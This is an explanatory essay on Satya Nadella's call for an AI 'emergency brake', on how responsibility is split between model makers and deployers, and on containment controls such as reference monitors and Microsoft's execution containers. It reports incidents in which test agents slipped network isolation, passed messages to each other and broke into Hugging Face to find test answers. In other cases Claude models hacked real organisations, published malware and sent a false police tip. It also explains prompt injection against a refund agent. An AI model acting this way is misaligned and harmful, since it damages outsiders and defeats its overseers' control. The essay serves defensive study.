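# Nadella's call for an AI emergency brake and the division of safety responsibility between model makers and deployers

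## What Nadella said and who is who in the AI supply chain

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, urged companies that use advanced artificial intelligence to keep an "emergency brake" on it, a way for an authorised person to pause or shut down an AI model in the middle of a task. He proposed the brake as part of a longer argument about responsibility. Usually one company trains a model, another runs it on its computers, a third builds a product around it, and a fourth uses that product in its business. If the system does harm, more than one of them could have prevented it. Nadella argued that the company using the system in its business remains responsible, whatever the model's maker has promised about safety. Contracts, statutes and insurance policies also divide that responsibility, but not always in the same way.

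Nadella makes the argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), a short essay he posted on X and his own website on 10 October. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had already used the image of a brake. In August 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him comparing the controls that AI would need to circuit breakers in an electricity supply and the emergency brake on a school bus. Smith was speaking of technologies in general. Nadella's essay calls for each company that runs a model to control the brake.

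Nadella had spent the summer arguing that companies that buy AI should have more control over it, at first on economic grounds. IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future* covered his essay of 14 June, "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", which warned that firms in every sector could cede their value to a few models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported his warning to enterprises that AI labs were taking their know-how. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reported that Nadella responded by backing deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reported that he again asked for greater enterprise control over models. By October he was arguing for that control on safety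 grounds, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents in which their models acted in unintended ways.

Nadella uses "Super Intelligence" in his title for the AI systems that companies already run, although the term usually means a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. His argument does not depend on the term. The blogger Nick Heer noticed that the essay never uses the word "artificial", and in *Satya Nadella and Marc Benioff, Toadies* (Heer, 2026) he attributed the new vocabulary to a wish to please the US administration. Nadella's own explanation is similar. *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reports that, when asked about the name in an interview that appeared on 21 October, he referred the question to the US president, who he said had chosen it.

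### The argument of the essay

Nadella begins with the loss of traceability in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can trace the fault to a particular path through the code. A frontier model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, a huge set of numbers that training has adjusted little by little, and Nadella observes that we cannot attribute a given output to particular weights or training data. Companies nevertheless give these models their most sensitive data and let them take actions that matter to the business.

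He concludes from those two facts that a company remains responsible when it hands such power to something nobody can fully inspect. "A model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility," he writes. An assurance here is any statement or document in which a model maker tells others that its model is safe enough to use.

Nadella concludes that companies should separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it. He seems to mean both that the model should not decide what it may access and that the model maker should not decide this either, because the organisation using the model should set those limits itself. The first point is about engineering, and the essay discusses it much more than the second, which also involves bargaining power between companies.

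The engineering starts from insider risk, an old category in corporate security. It is the danger that someone with legitimate access does harm through malice, by mistake or because an attacker has taken over. Nadella wants companies to treat frontier models as an insider risk. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, though he does not accuse the models of malice. He says companies have decades of practice with such actors. They verify each person's identity, grant only the access the job needs, log what the person does and isolate the systems that person should not reach.

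He then considers two easier remedies and finds both too weak to stand alone. One is to read the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they act, and Nadella calls access to it non-negotiable. He rejects the excuse that a model reasons in "neuralese", internal numbers that are never turned into readable words. But he concedes that a readable chain of thought may not reflect the model's actual reasoning. The other remedy is to have models check each other. He recommends that too, but warns that a company may end up with an opaque model inside opaque software, monitored by a second opaque model.

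So the controls have to sit outside the model. Nadella traces the idea to a security principle from the 1970s, under which a program must have no way to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He closes the essay with seven principles, which in brief are these:

- Model diversity: no important outcome hangs on one model, and no model verifies its own work.
- Observe everything: each meaningful action leaves a tamper-proof record that people can read.
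- Verifiability: testing of the whole system never stops, and it includes attacks, failures and odd cases.
- Independent controls: the organisation decides for itself what a model can reach and do.
- Independent auditability: no single model controls both the behaviour and the evidence about it.
- Containment: the organisation presumes the model compromised from the outset and can halt it mid-task.
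- Incident disclosure: those affected hear of a failure promptly, and the industry learns which controls failed.

Although Nadella addresses companies that use AI, they could not carry out all of this alone. A retailer or a bank can buy from two model makers and insist on logs, but only the model maker can make a model's reasoning readable. Under incident disclosure, Nadella also asks for implementation details that alter how an AI system behaves while it runs, and those usually belong to whoever wrote the surrounding software. Nadella is therefore also making demands of other companies in the supply chain, though he names none of them.

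### What he wrote about assurances, and how reporters put it

Reporters softened the key sentence. Bloomberg reported, in a syndicated story that the Deccan Chronicle ran as *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), that those who deploy advanced AI "should not simply rely" on assurances from model makers. The news agency IANS similarly reported, in Prokerala's *Nadella calls for AI emergency brake* (2026), that organisations should not rely solely on such assurances.

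Those versions tell a company how far to believe what a model maker reports, and a company could satisfy them by reading the documents and running some tests of its own. Nadella's sentence is about who answers for the outcome, and it applies even when the assurance is honest, detailed and correct. A company might check everything it reasonably can, find nothing wrong, and then suffer a failure that no test would have caught. It would have fully followed Bloomberg's version but would still be responsible under Nadella's. His rule is stricter, and it is the one to compare with contracts and statutes.

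Nadella's statement that assurances do not relieve "us" of responsibility is compatible with the model maker being responsible too, since he never writes that the duty moves from one party to the other. He also does not specify what kind of responsibility he means. A company might accept that it must supervise an AI system and apologise for its errors, while holding a contract under which the model maker pays for the damage.

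Nadella also sets aside, deliberately or at least conveniently, "the hard problem of alignment", the problem of getting a model to pursue what its makers and users intend. He partly explained why in the October interview. Scaling, the practice of making models more capable by training larger ones on more data and computing power, had worked far better than he expected in 2018, whereas "alignment seems elusive", as Quasim quoted him. He hoped researchers would solve it eventually. Starting with containment is reasonable if one expects to run unaligned or doubtfully aligned models for some years, but it means Nadella says little in the essay about how much effort model makers should put into the model itself.

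In his essay, Nadella calls for industry standards for containment but proposes no body to write them and no date. He does not mention the pacing of AI development, which he had endorsed a month earlier. He also announces no change to Microsoft's contracts, either with the customers who buy AI from the company or with the model makers whose products it resells. This last omission is probably the most important in an essay about where responsibility lies, because those contracts already allocate a good deal of that responsibility.

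Nadella's post drew responses on X from Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, and from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, the division that develops Microsoft's models (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

### Five roles, one damaged table

The AI supply chain has at least five roles, though Nadella writes of only two parties, a "model provider" and "us". Suppose a furniture retailer buys a customer-service application from a software firm to deal with customers whose deliveries arrive damaged. The software firm has never trained a language model. It pays for access to one that another company, such as OpenAI, has trained and that runs in a cloud company's data centre. A customer opens the chat window on the retailer's site and writes that her new table has a split leg.

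In this example, OpenAI is the model maker, the organisation that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The cloud company is the host, which runs the model on its computers for customers. The software firm is the application builder. The retailer, which uses the system in its own business, is the deployer, and the woman with the table is the end user. Nadella's word "provider" fits the model maker best, though a deployer that buys access through a cloud company might well think of the host as its provider.

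The woman is dealing with an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and other software. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot move money. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tasks, tools and memory and runs its steps. Here the harness sends the model the woman's message, the retailer's instructions and a list of tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and booking couriers. The model outputs a request to look up her order. The harness performs the lookup and returns the result, the model produces its next request, and this repeats until she has a refund and a date for the courier.

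Those tools and their permissions make up the action space, the set of things the agent is technically able to do. If the refund tool rejects anything above €500, the agent cannot pay a customer €5,000 in one go, however persuasive he is. Nadella wants the model, the harness and the action space kept apart so that such limits hold whatever the model outputs.

Suppose another customer hides a line in his complaint telling the agent to refund him and let him keep the table, and the agent complies. The model maker could have trained the model to better resist such instructions. The builder could have added a check to the harness before any refund goes out. The retailer could have set a lower limit or had an employee approve each payment. The host could have shut the model off, but it had no reason to, because it can't tell this refund from any other. Under Nadella's rule, the retailer is responsible.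 That makes some sense, because it is the only one of the four companies that knows what a normal refund looks like. But it also probably knows the least about the model, and it can adjust only the settings the builder exposes. Nadella's fourth principle, that organisations should determine for themselves what a model can do, depends on the builder giving them that control.

One company can hold several roles, depending partly on the type of model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights (the trained parameters) and sells access, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A bank that downloads an open-weight model, installs it on its own servers and writes its own harness is host, builder and deployer at once. The bank gains a great deal of control, including the power to shut the model down without asking anyone, but no one upstream can monitor the model for misuse or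 withdraw a faulty version. Nadella asks for the same treatment of closed and open-weight models. That is right as far as containment goes, but a deployer running an open-weight model has less help from upstream when something breaks.

### Microsoft's four positions

Microsoft fills every role in the supply chain above the end user. It makes models. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on its new in-house superintelligence team under Suleyman, and it now has its own family of models, called MAI. It also hosts models through its cloud business, Azure, which grew 40% in the third quarter of Microsoft's 2026 financial year. The Miami Herald, which gave that figure in June 2026, put Microsoft's annual AI revenue above $37 billion and described the company's preferred outcome as a platform that wins regardless of which model runs on it.

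As a builder, Microsoft sells Copilot, its line of AI assistants, and partly controls which models they use. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft CEO Compares the AI Boom to Outsourcing* noted in June that an automatic mode sends easier tasks to cheaper models. Some Copilot products rely on one outside supplier. In a note accompanying Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, also from June, the interviewer reported finding no documentation for running Copilot Cowork on any models but Anthropic's. Microsoft is also a large-scale deployer. Nadella has said that AI writes up to 30% of the company's own code, though that figure is now old.

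Microsoft also sells a kind of safeguard that Nadella recommends in the essay. In the October interview, he discussed Agent 365, a product that organisations use to manage and govern their agents.

These positions complicate the word "us" in Nadella's central sentence. If Nadella is speaking for Microsoft as a deployer, then Microsoft is responsible for what AI does in its own operations, even when OpenAI or Anthropic made the model. But Microsoft also gives assurances to its customers, and by the same rule those assurances do not relieve the customers of responsibility. If a customer's Copilot ran on an MAI model in Azure, Microsoft would be the model maker, host and builder, but under Nadella's rule the customer would still be responsible for what the agent did.

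## What model makers' assurances contain and what deployers can check

Nadella's rule would be easier to accept if deployers could check everything a model maker tells them, but they can check only some of it. A retailer can find out fairly cheaply whether a new model handles complaints better than the old one. It has no comparable way to find out whether the model would act recklessly in a situation nobody has tested, so it depends on the maker's own tests and on the few outsiders the maker gives access to.

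Anthropic is a useful example because it publishes several kinds of safety document and in 2026 had to correct some of what it had published.

### From the first test to the customer

A model maker's assurance starts with internal tests, some of which test hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the procedure. Testers give the model a fictional scenario and ask it to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They run the model without the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have, because they want to measure what the underlying model can do. The tested system therefore differs slightly from the product on sale.

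Outside evaluators have very different amounts of access, as some firms build tests for Anthropic while others read its documents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed part of an August report on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers worked from the report alone and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A review of this kind can catch a bad argument but not a test record that Anthropic overlooked, because the reviewers never see the records.

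The maker then uses its evidence to judge risk under its safety framework, a written policy that sets out the dangers it looks for and the safeguards each would require. California law now requires large developers to publish one. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a practice run for those reports, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk.

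In 2025, Bowman and colleagues used "very low" to describe the risk that a model would act on its own, against its makers' intentions, in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. An agent that refunds the wrong customer once in every two hundred complaints would cost a retailer real money without contributing to a catastrophe. If Anthropic still uses "very low" in the 2025 sense, the rating can be correct and still give the retailer almost no information about its refunds.

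Anthropic relies partly on an earlier model's rating when it assesses a new one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was rated "very low" on alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. The reasoning is sensible enough, but a mistake about Fable 5 would carry over into the judgement on Opus 5.

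The model maker also sets the thresholds and can change them. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected to a change in Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover any model that could significantly help people seeking such weapons, but it now covers only models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, which is a higher bar. In its policy, Anthropic called the change a revision, but in the system card it called it a clarification, so someone who read only the card could easily have missed that the threshold had changed.

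A system card is a maker's report on a new model's abilities, tests and risks, published with the model. It is probably the only one of these documents that many deployers will open. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, covers a single model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The table lists the main claims from the opening summaries of the Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 cards, and what a deployer could do with each.

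| Claim | What a deployer can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 improves on Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long office tasks | Repeat the test | It can buy access to both models and run its own work through them |
| Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 | Repeat it in part | It can compare the two on its own tasks, but "overall" depends on which tests Anthropic chose |
| Safeguards stop Fable 5.1 from doing certain high-risk tasks | Repeat it in part | It can see refusals, but cannot list the requests that would slip through |
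| Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties | Read about it | Anthropic holds the test records and the earlier models' results |
| Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk | Read about it | No customer can run a test for catastrophe |
| The tests covered the situations that matter (implied) | Learn nothing | Anthropic itself found one gap only after an accident |

The retailer, at the end of this chain, can read the same public card as anyone else, and the card covers only the model. Anthropic's testers have never seen the retailer's refund tool, its instructions to the agent or the software firm's harness. Any warranty made specifically to the retailer would be in a contract, most likely with the software firm.

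### The incidents before the essay

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents that tested the last row of the table. In nearly all of them, the model maker was also the deployer, usually running the model in a test and often with weaker safeguards than customers get.

The largest incident began inside OpenAI, which described it in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was testing the hacking ability of several models, chiefly a research model it never intended to release. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most settings, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They left each other messages, shared what they found, and in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to their test questions.

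An OpenAI team had noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how extensively the agents had been communicating, so they repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the alert with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then locked away the research model's weights, delayed some of its training runs, restricted internet access and put much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning.

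OpenAI found in its investigation that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the intrusion. The agents seldom gave up. This matters to deployers because they also set tasks that can't be done, usually without knowing it.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July its staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and within a day they had found three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. A partner firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the case that later troubled Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. Within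 about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and continued after writing that the target was real. Anthropic judged the impact of this attack the most serious of the three because the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

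Nobody had noticed the cases at the time. Anthropic could reach only two of the affected organisations, and both first heard of the cases from Anthropic. The company stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began. It has since set conditions for outside partners and added monitors that can block a run in progress. In August, while collecting further records to show METR, its staff found a fourth case, from January.

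In another case, the deployer was an outside organisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic's account of its own incidents also changed. On 30 July it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By 9 September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed what the model did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Anthropic now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever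 way lets it continue. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

In the same assessment, Anthropic admitted that it had seen no warning of anything so serious in its checks before release. It had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and also mixed signs that the environment was simulated with signs that it was real.

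Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test, so Anthropic is unsure how worrying the figure is. The Opus 5 card is dated the day Anthropic's reviewers found the first three incidents. Its statement that Opus 5 had no *new* concerning properties still holds, since Mythos 5 did much worse, but a deployer who read it in July would be unlikely to have expected a rate of about 30%.

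The false police tip was a smaller matter but closer to ordinary business use. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated Anthropic test. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), drawing on the company's report, noted that the site gave no description of a perpetrator.

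The police system marked the model's false tip as spam, and no detective saw it. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable. Anthropic published the case on 9 October, the day before Nadella's essay, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The same report covers models that worked round a paywall or a limit in their own web tool, sometimes on US government sites. Anthropic judged that the real-world effects were minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

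Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not mention forms. Any company that writes instructions for an agent is likely to leave a similar gap eventually.

The break-ins are weak evidence about how often a customer's agent would attack anyone, since the models were told to hack something and lacked their usual safeguards. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the behaviour. Anthropic found that one set of its commercial filters would have blocked its three main incidents and another set would have blocked two of them. The incidents are better evidence about how quickly a deployer would notice an attack. These companies know their models better than any customer does and kept full records,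 yet they took between about a week and roughly seven months to notice. A deployer with less complete logs and no specialists should not expect to notice sooner.

### Why a sound assurance can fail in use

Even if the maker tested the model thoroughly and reported the results candidly, the model could still misbehave at the retailer. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains why test results carry over poorly from one setting to another. Ordinary software follows rules written by engineers, so its behaviour is largely predictable in normal use. Training gives a model tendencies instead, and nobody can reliably predict how it will respond to a new input, even one very similar to what it met in training. Many models also respond differently when given the same input again. Good behaviour in a test therefore makes trouble less likely but doesn't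 rule it out.

The deployer then adds its own tools and data. Rescorla points out that an agent becomes more powerful whenever someone connects another tool, even if the model doesn't change. The retailer could read the system card, connect the refund tool, and end up with a much more dangerous agent even though the card was still accurate.

An agent can go wrong while handling ordinary office files. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, several of them from Microsoft, wrote 90 tasks for *Just Do It!?* (2025) to test agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. The tasks fall into three groups of thirty. Those in the first group look harmless until the agent opens a file, such as a request to share an agenda that contains private notes. Those in the second leave out something important. For example, the user asks the agent to run a tidying script, but the folder contains two scripts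 and the wrong one deletes everything. Those in the third are impossible or contradict themselves, such as an order to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

The researchers ran nine models on these tasks in an isolated virtual machine, with at most 15 steps per task. Another model judged whether each agent had pursued its goal blindly, regardless of safety, feasibility or context, and whether it had carried out the harmful action. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. On average, the agents pursued the goal blindly in 80.8% of tasks and carried out the harmful action in 41.3%. Rates of blind pursuit ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 at 85.5%. Telling the agents to consider the context, or to stop and reflect before acting, reduced the risk somewhat, but it remained substantial.

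Newer models have superseded all nine, so the percentages no longer describe what a company would buy today. They also never measured how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary office work, because the authors refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced it. The study is still useful to a deployer, partly because none of the requests was openly harmful, so a filter that looked only at requests would have caught little. The authors also committed to publishing their tasks, which makes this one of the few safety tests that a deployer could repeat in full on any model it is considering.

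A deployer would have to repeat its tests often. Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. A maker issues a new card with each release, but a deployer that spent the summer testing the older model would have to start again. Sometimes it may not know that it needs to. In the automatic mode of Microsoft's Copilot, the software picks the model according to the task, so a customer might struggle to say which card applied to yesterday's work.

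When something goes wrong, the maker may be unable to explain it. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 supports Nadella's point about traceability, because the company searched the model's training for a single root cause of its biased reasoning and did not find one. Anthropic suspects, with some evidence, that newer training exercises have reduced the problem, but it could offer customers only a hypothesis about why the model behaved as it did.

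Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, has not settled the matter either. Anthropic analysed the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found only weak evidence that what the model wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. A model's written reasoning is well worth reading, but readers cannot assume it is a complete or faithful record of why the model acted.

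### The case for better assurances

Someone could accept all of this and still think Nadella drew the wrong lesson, because model makers could strengthen weak assurances and every customer would benefit at once. Having thousands of retailers and banks each probe the same model would be wasteful, and most would do it badly. They also lack access to much of the evidence. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents, it scanned about 481 million records of model activity and needed Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which no deployer could do from outside.

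Nadella has some sympathy with this view. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026) reported that he supported embedded evaluators, an idea that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also raised. The term seems to mean outside specialists who work within a laboratory and have continuing access to its models, records and staff. He did not include the proposal among the seven principles of his October essay, although it would be consistent with his call for independent auditability.

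METR's recent work illustrates the difference access makes. Its review of the August risk report rested on one document. For the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation that can be extended. METR can see records from well beyond the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The fourth break-in came to light before the investigation proper began, and only because Anthropic was gathering records for METR. Jurkovic and colleagues also expect different terms for their future reviews, after a newer announcement in which Anthropic promised independent evaluators more access than the group had.

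Outside audits are a less frequent check, in which an auditor compares what the maker has published with the maker's own records and framework. Illinois will require such audits of large developers every year from 2028. An auditor might well have asked why Anthropic called the same change to its weapons threshold a revision in one document and a clarification in another.

Neither remedy is fully independent if the maker decides what outsiders may see and publish. Outside testing also carries dangers. An outside partner built the tests in which Claude broke into real companies, and Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in a test that the British government's specialists were running. Anthropic also considers it an open research problem to design tests that show how a model will behave once it is in use. Even an excellent evaluator at Anthropic would never see the retailer's refund tool. Better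 assurances would give the retailer a clearer idea of what the model might do, but the retailer would still need to limit refunds.

Anthropic publishes its system cards when it releases a model, so deployers learn little from them about models kept for internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic each had an internal research model involved in the break-ins, and neither company planned to release that model. OpenAI says its model is similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also in the tests, and Anthropic says its own is about as capable as Mythos 5. Anthropic's model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but that may have been luck, because it usually continued when the company reran the episode from different points.

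Neither model was for sale, so their behaviour does not show that any current system card is wrong. But a model can harm outsiders without being sold, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. In that case the maker is the only deployer, and outsiders have no assurance to check unless it gives evaluators access.

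## Controls outside the model and the emergency brake

A deployer that cannot find out everything a model might do can still limit what the model can do. Computer scientists worked out the basic method half a century ago to control programs they could not trust because somebody else had written them. In 1972 the consultant James Anderson studied for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances could share one computer, even if some of them wrote hostile programs. He described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that intercepts each request a program makes to use a resource and checks it against a list of what the program may do. This method does not depend on inspecting the programs.

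Anderson required that programs be unable to tamper with the monitor, that every request pass through it, and that it be small enough to test completely. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out design principles that security engineers still use. One is least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Another is to refuse any access that hasn't been expressly allowed, so that if an administrator forgets a case, the program gets too little access rather than too much.

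Nadella cites no paper for his 1970s principle, but it combines Anderson's first two conditions. He leaves out the third, perhaps because no company could meet it today. Nobody can completely test Windows or a cloud identity service, so the controls around an agent are large programs with their own faults.

### One refund and four controls

For the furniture retailer, the untrusted program is the agent that handles complaints, so the refund limit has to be somewhere the agent cannot change or ignore it. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is not enough, because, as engineers at Microsoft point out, a prompt cannot guarantee what an agent will do. They add that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

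Suppose the agent requests a €300 refund for the table with the split leg. Four controls outside the model can bear on that request.

| Control | What it takes in | What it decides | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The credential that comes with the request | Whether this is the refund agent, and for whom it is acting | Sign-ins and refused sign-ins |
| Permissions | The identity, the action, the order and the amount | Whether to pay, refuse or ask an employee | The decision and the rule that produced it |
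| Container | The agent software's attempts to open files and network connections | Whether each file or address lies inside the boundary | The attempts it blocked |
| Log | Reports from the other three | Nothing, though an alarm can draw on it | The whole sequence, where the agent cannot alter it |

If an agent uses an employee's account, the log shows the employee paying the refund, and the retailer cannot withdraw the agent's access without locking the employee out too. It is easy to neglect giving the agent its own identity because it works well without one. If the agent can also read a file containing the payment system's password, it can do anything that password allows, including things its refund tool would have rejected. It is safer to keep the password in a separate service that makes the payment for the agent.

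The tools need similar care. Rescorla notes that the safety of a given tool is hard to judge because tools can do anything from making a single web request to running any command on the user's computer. A tool that can only refund an existing order once, to the card used to pay for it, is much easier to assess, and it gives the permission check a few definite facts to compare with a rule.

The retailer could still lose money even if all four controls worked perfectly. When a customer hides an instruction in his complaint and the agent refunds him, the request comes from the right agent, over a permitted connection and for a permitted amount. The programmer Norman Hardy described this problem in 1988 and named it the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately has. The reference monitor was never meant to solve this problem, because its list of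 permissions specifies whether the agent may pay refunds, but not which customers deserve them.

Rescorla summarizes best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage. For the retailer, that means setting limits in business terms, such as one refund per order, three per customer per year, or a maximum total per hour. These limits would stop the same trick from working five hundred times, though they would not prevent the first bad refund.

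### What Microsoft has shipped

Microsoft's main product for the container is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026, three days before Nadella published his essay. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told the launch audience that the new generation of agents was a "nonstarter" without MXC. Nvidia is building its own agent software on MXC, so Huang had a stake in its success.

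A developer who uses MXC lists the resources a task needs, mainly files and network destinations. In its announcement, Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent can read and change the site's code, but it can only read the live server's settings, which it needs to understand how the site runs. If the model plans to change those settings because that is the quickest way to finish, Windows is supposed to block the change, whether the model, a plugin or a tool attempts it. The agent's code cannot grant itself more access because the policy is outside the agent's control.

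The container can hold one piece of model-written code or the whole agent, and developers can choose how strongly to isolate it. In June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) set out the options. Process isolation is light and fast, and restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Session isolation gives the agent its own desktop, clipboard and user account, so Windows can attribute all the agent's actions to it. For riskier work, Microsoft planned very small virtual machines with hardware-enforced boundaries, citing language models' growing ability to escape from sandboxes. Windows 365 for Agents runs the agent on a cloud PC that the company can discard if someone compromises it.

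InfoQ (2026) relayed a technical write-up of the preview version, which cited Microsoft's own warning that developers should not yet treat MXC profiles as security boundaries. Some policies allowed too much, and the filter on outgoing network traffic did not work. Microsoft has since released the product for general use, but a deployer should still test the filter before relying on it, because an attacker who takes over an agent often wants to send data out. The deployer should also check that the policy is enforced. Security tools of this kind often have a permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them so that administrators can see what a policy would break.

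In October, Microsoft still said several controls that a deployer would want were coming "soon". Entra, its identity service, would help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Agent 365 would extend its monitoring and policies to agents running on a user's own machine. According to Millward, policies in Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices, were also to come.

The Intune policies had arrived by 17 November, when a Microsoft employee published Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune*. An administrator can now limit what agents may do by marking folders as closed, read-only or open to changes, and by deciding whether agents get network access. When an agent requests a container from Windows, Windows grants the request if it falls within these limits. Otherwise, it refuses and returns enough information for the agent to adjust. The developer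 still chooses how to contain the agent, but the deployer sets the maximum access. This fits Nadella's principle of independent controls fairly well.

Anderson's second condition, that every request must pass through the monitor, is harder to meet. The ceiling applies to agents whose developers have adopted MXC and which Microsoft's security software, Defender, can identify. The first two are GitHub Copilot CLI, from a Microsoft subsidiary, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and coverage initially extends to process containers. A company can also use Microsoft's Intune to forbid an agent entirely. If Intune finds a forbidden application on a computer, it can cut the whole computer off from company resources until the employee removes the application, even while the agent is idle. In the preview version, companies cannot select editor extensions, standalone programs or npm packages to forbid, and npm,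 a public code library, is a common way to install coding agents.

These controls also apply to agents on machines the company manages. The retailer's complaints agent runs on the software firm's systems, so the retailer's Intune settings do not affect it. The software firm could put the agent in a container, and the retailer could ask for that in its contract.

Microsoft's October announcement describes limits on what an agent can reach, but no emergency brake. Some of the company's other products come closer. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) described controls, new in late October, that give each agent a risk score and reduce its access as the score rises. That would work as an automatic brake on access, though only customers with Microsoft's E7 licence can use all of it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for developers lists kill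 switches and circuit breakers (software that cuts off a service after too many failures). An August version of the notes published with Microsoft's MXC code includes a "stop" command for session containers.

A builder could assemble an emergency brake from these parts, but someone would still have to connect them to an alarm, the payment system, and an employee with the authority to use them.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

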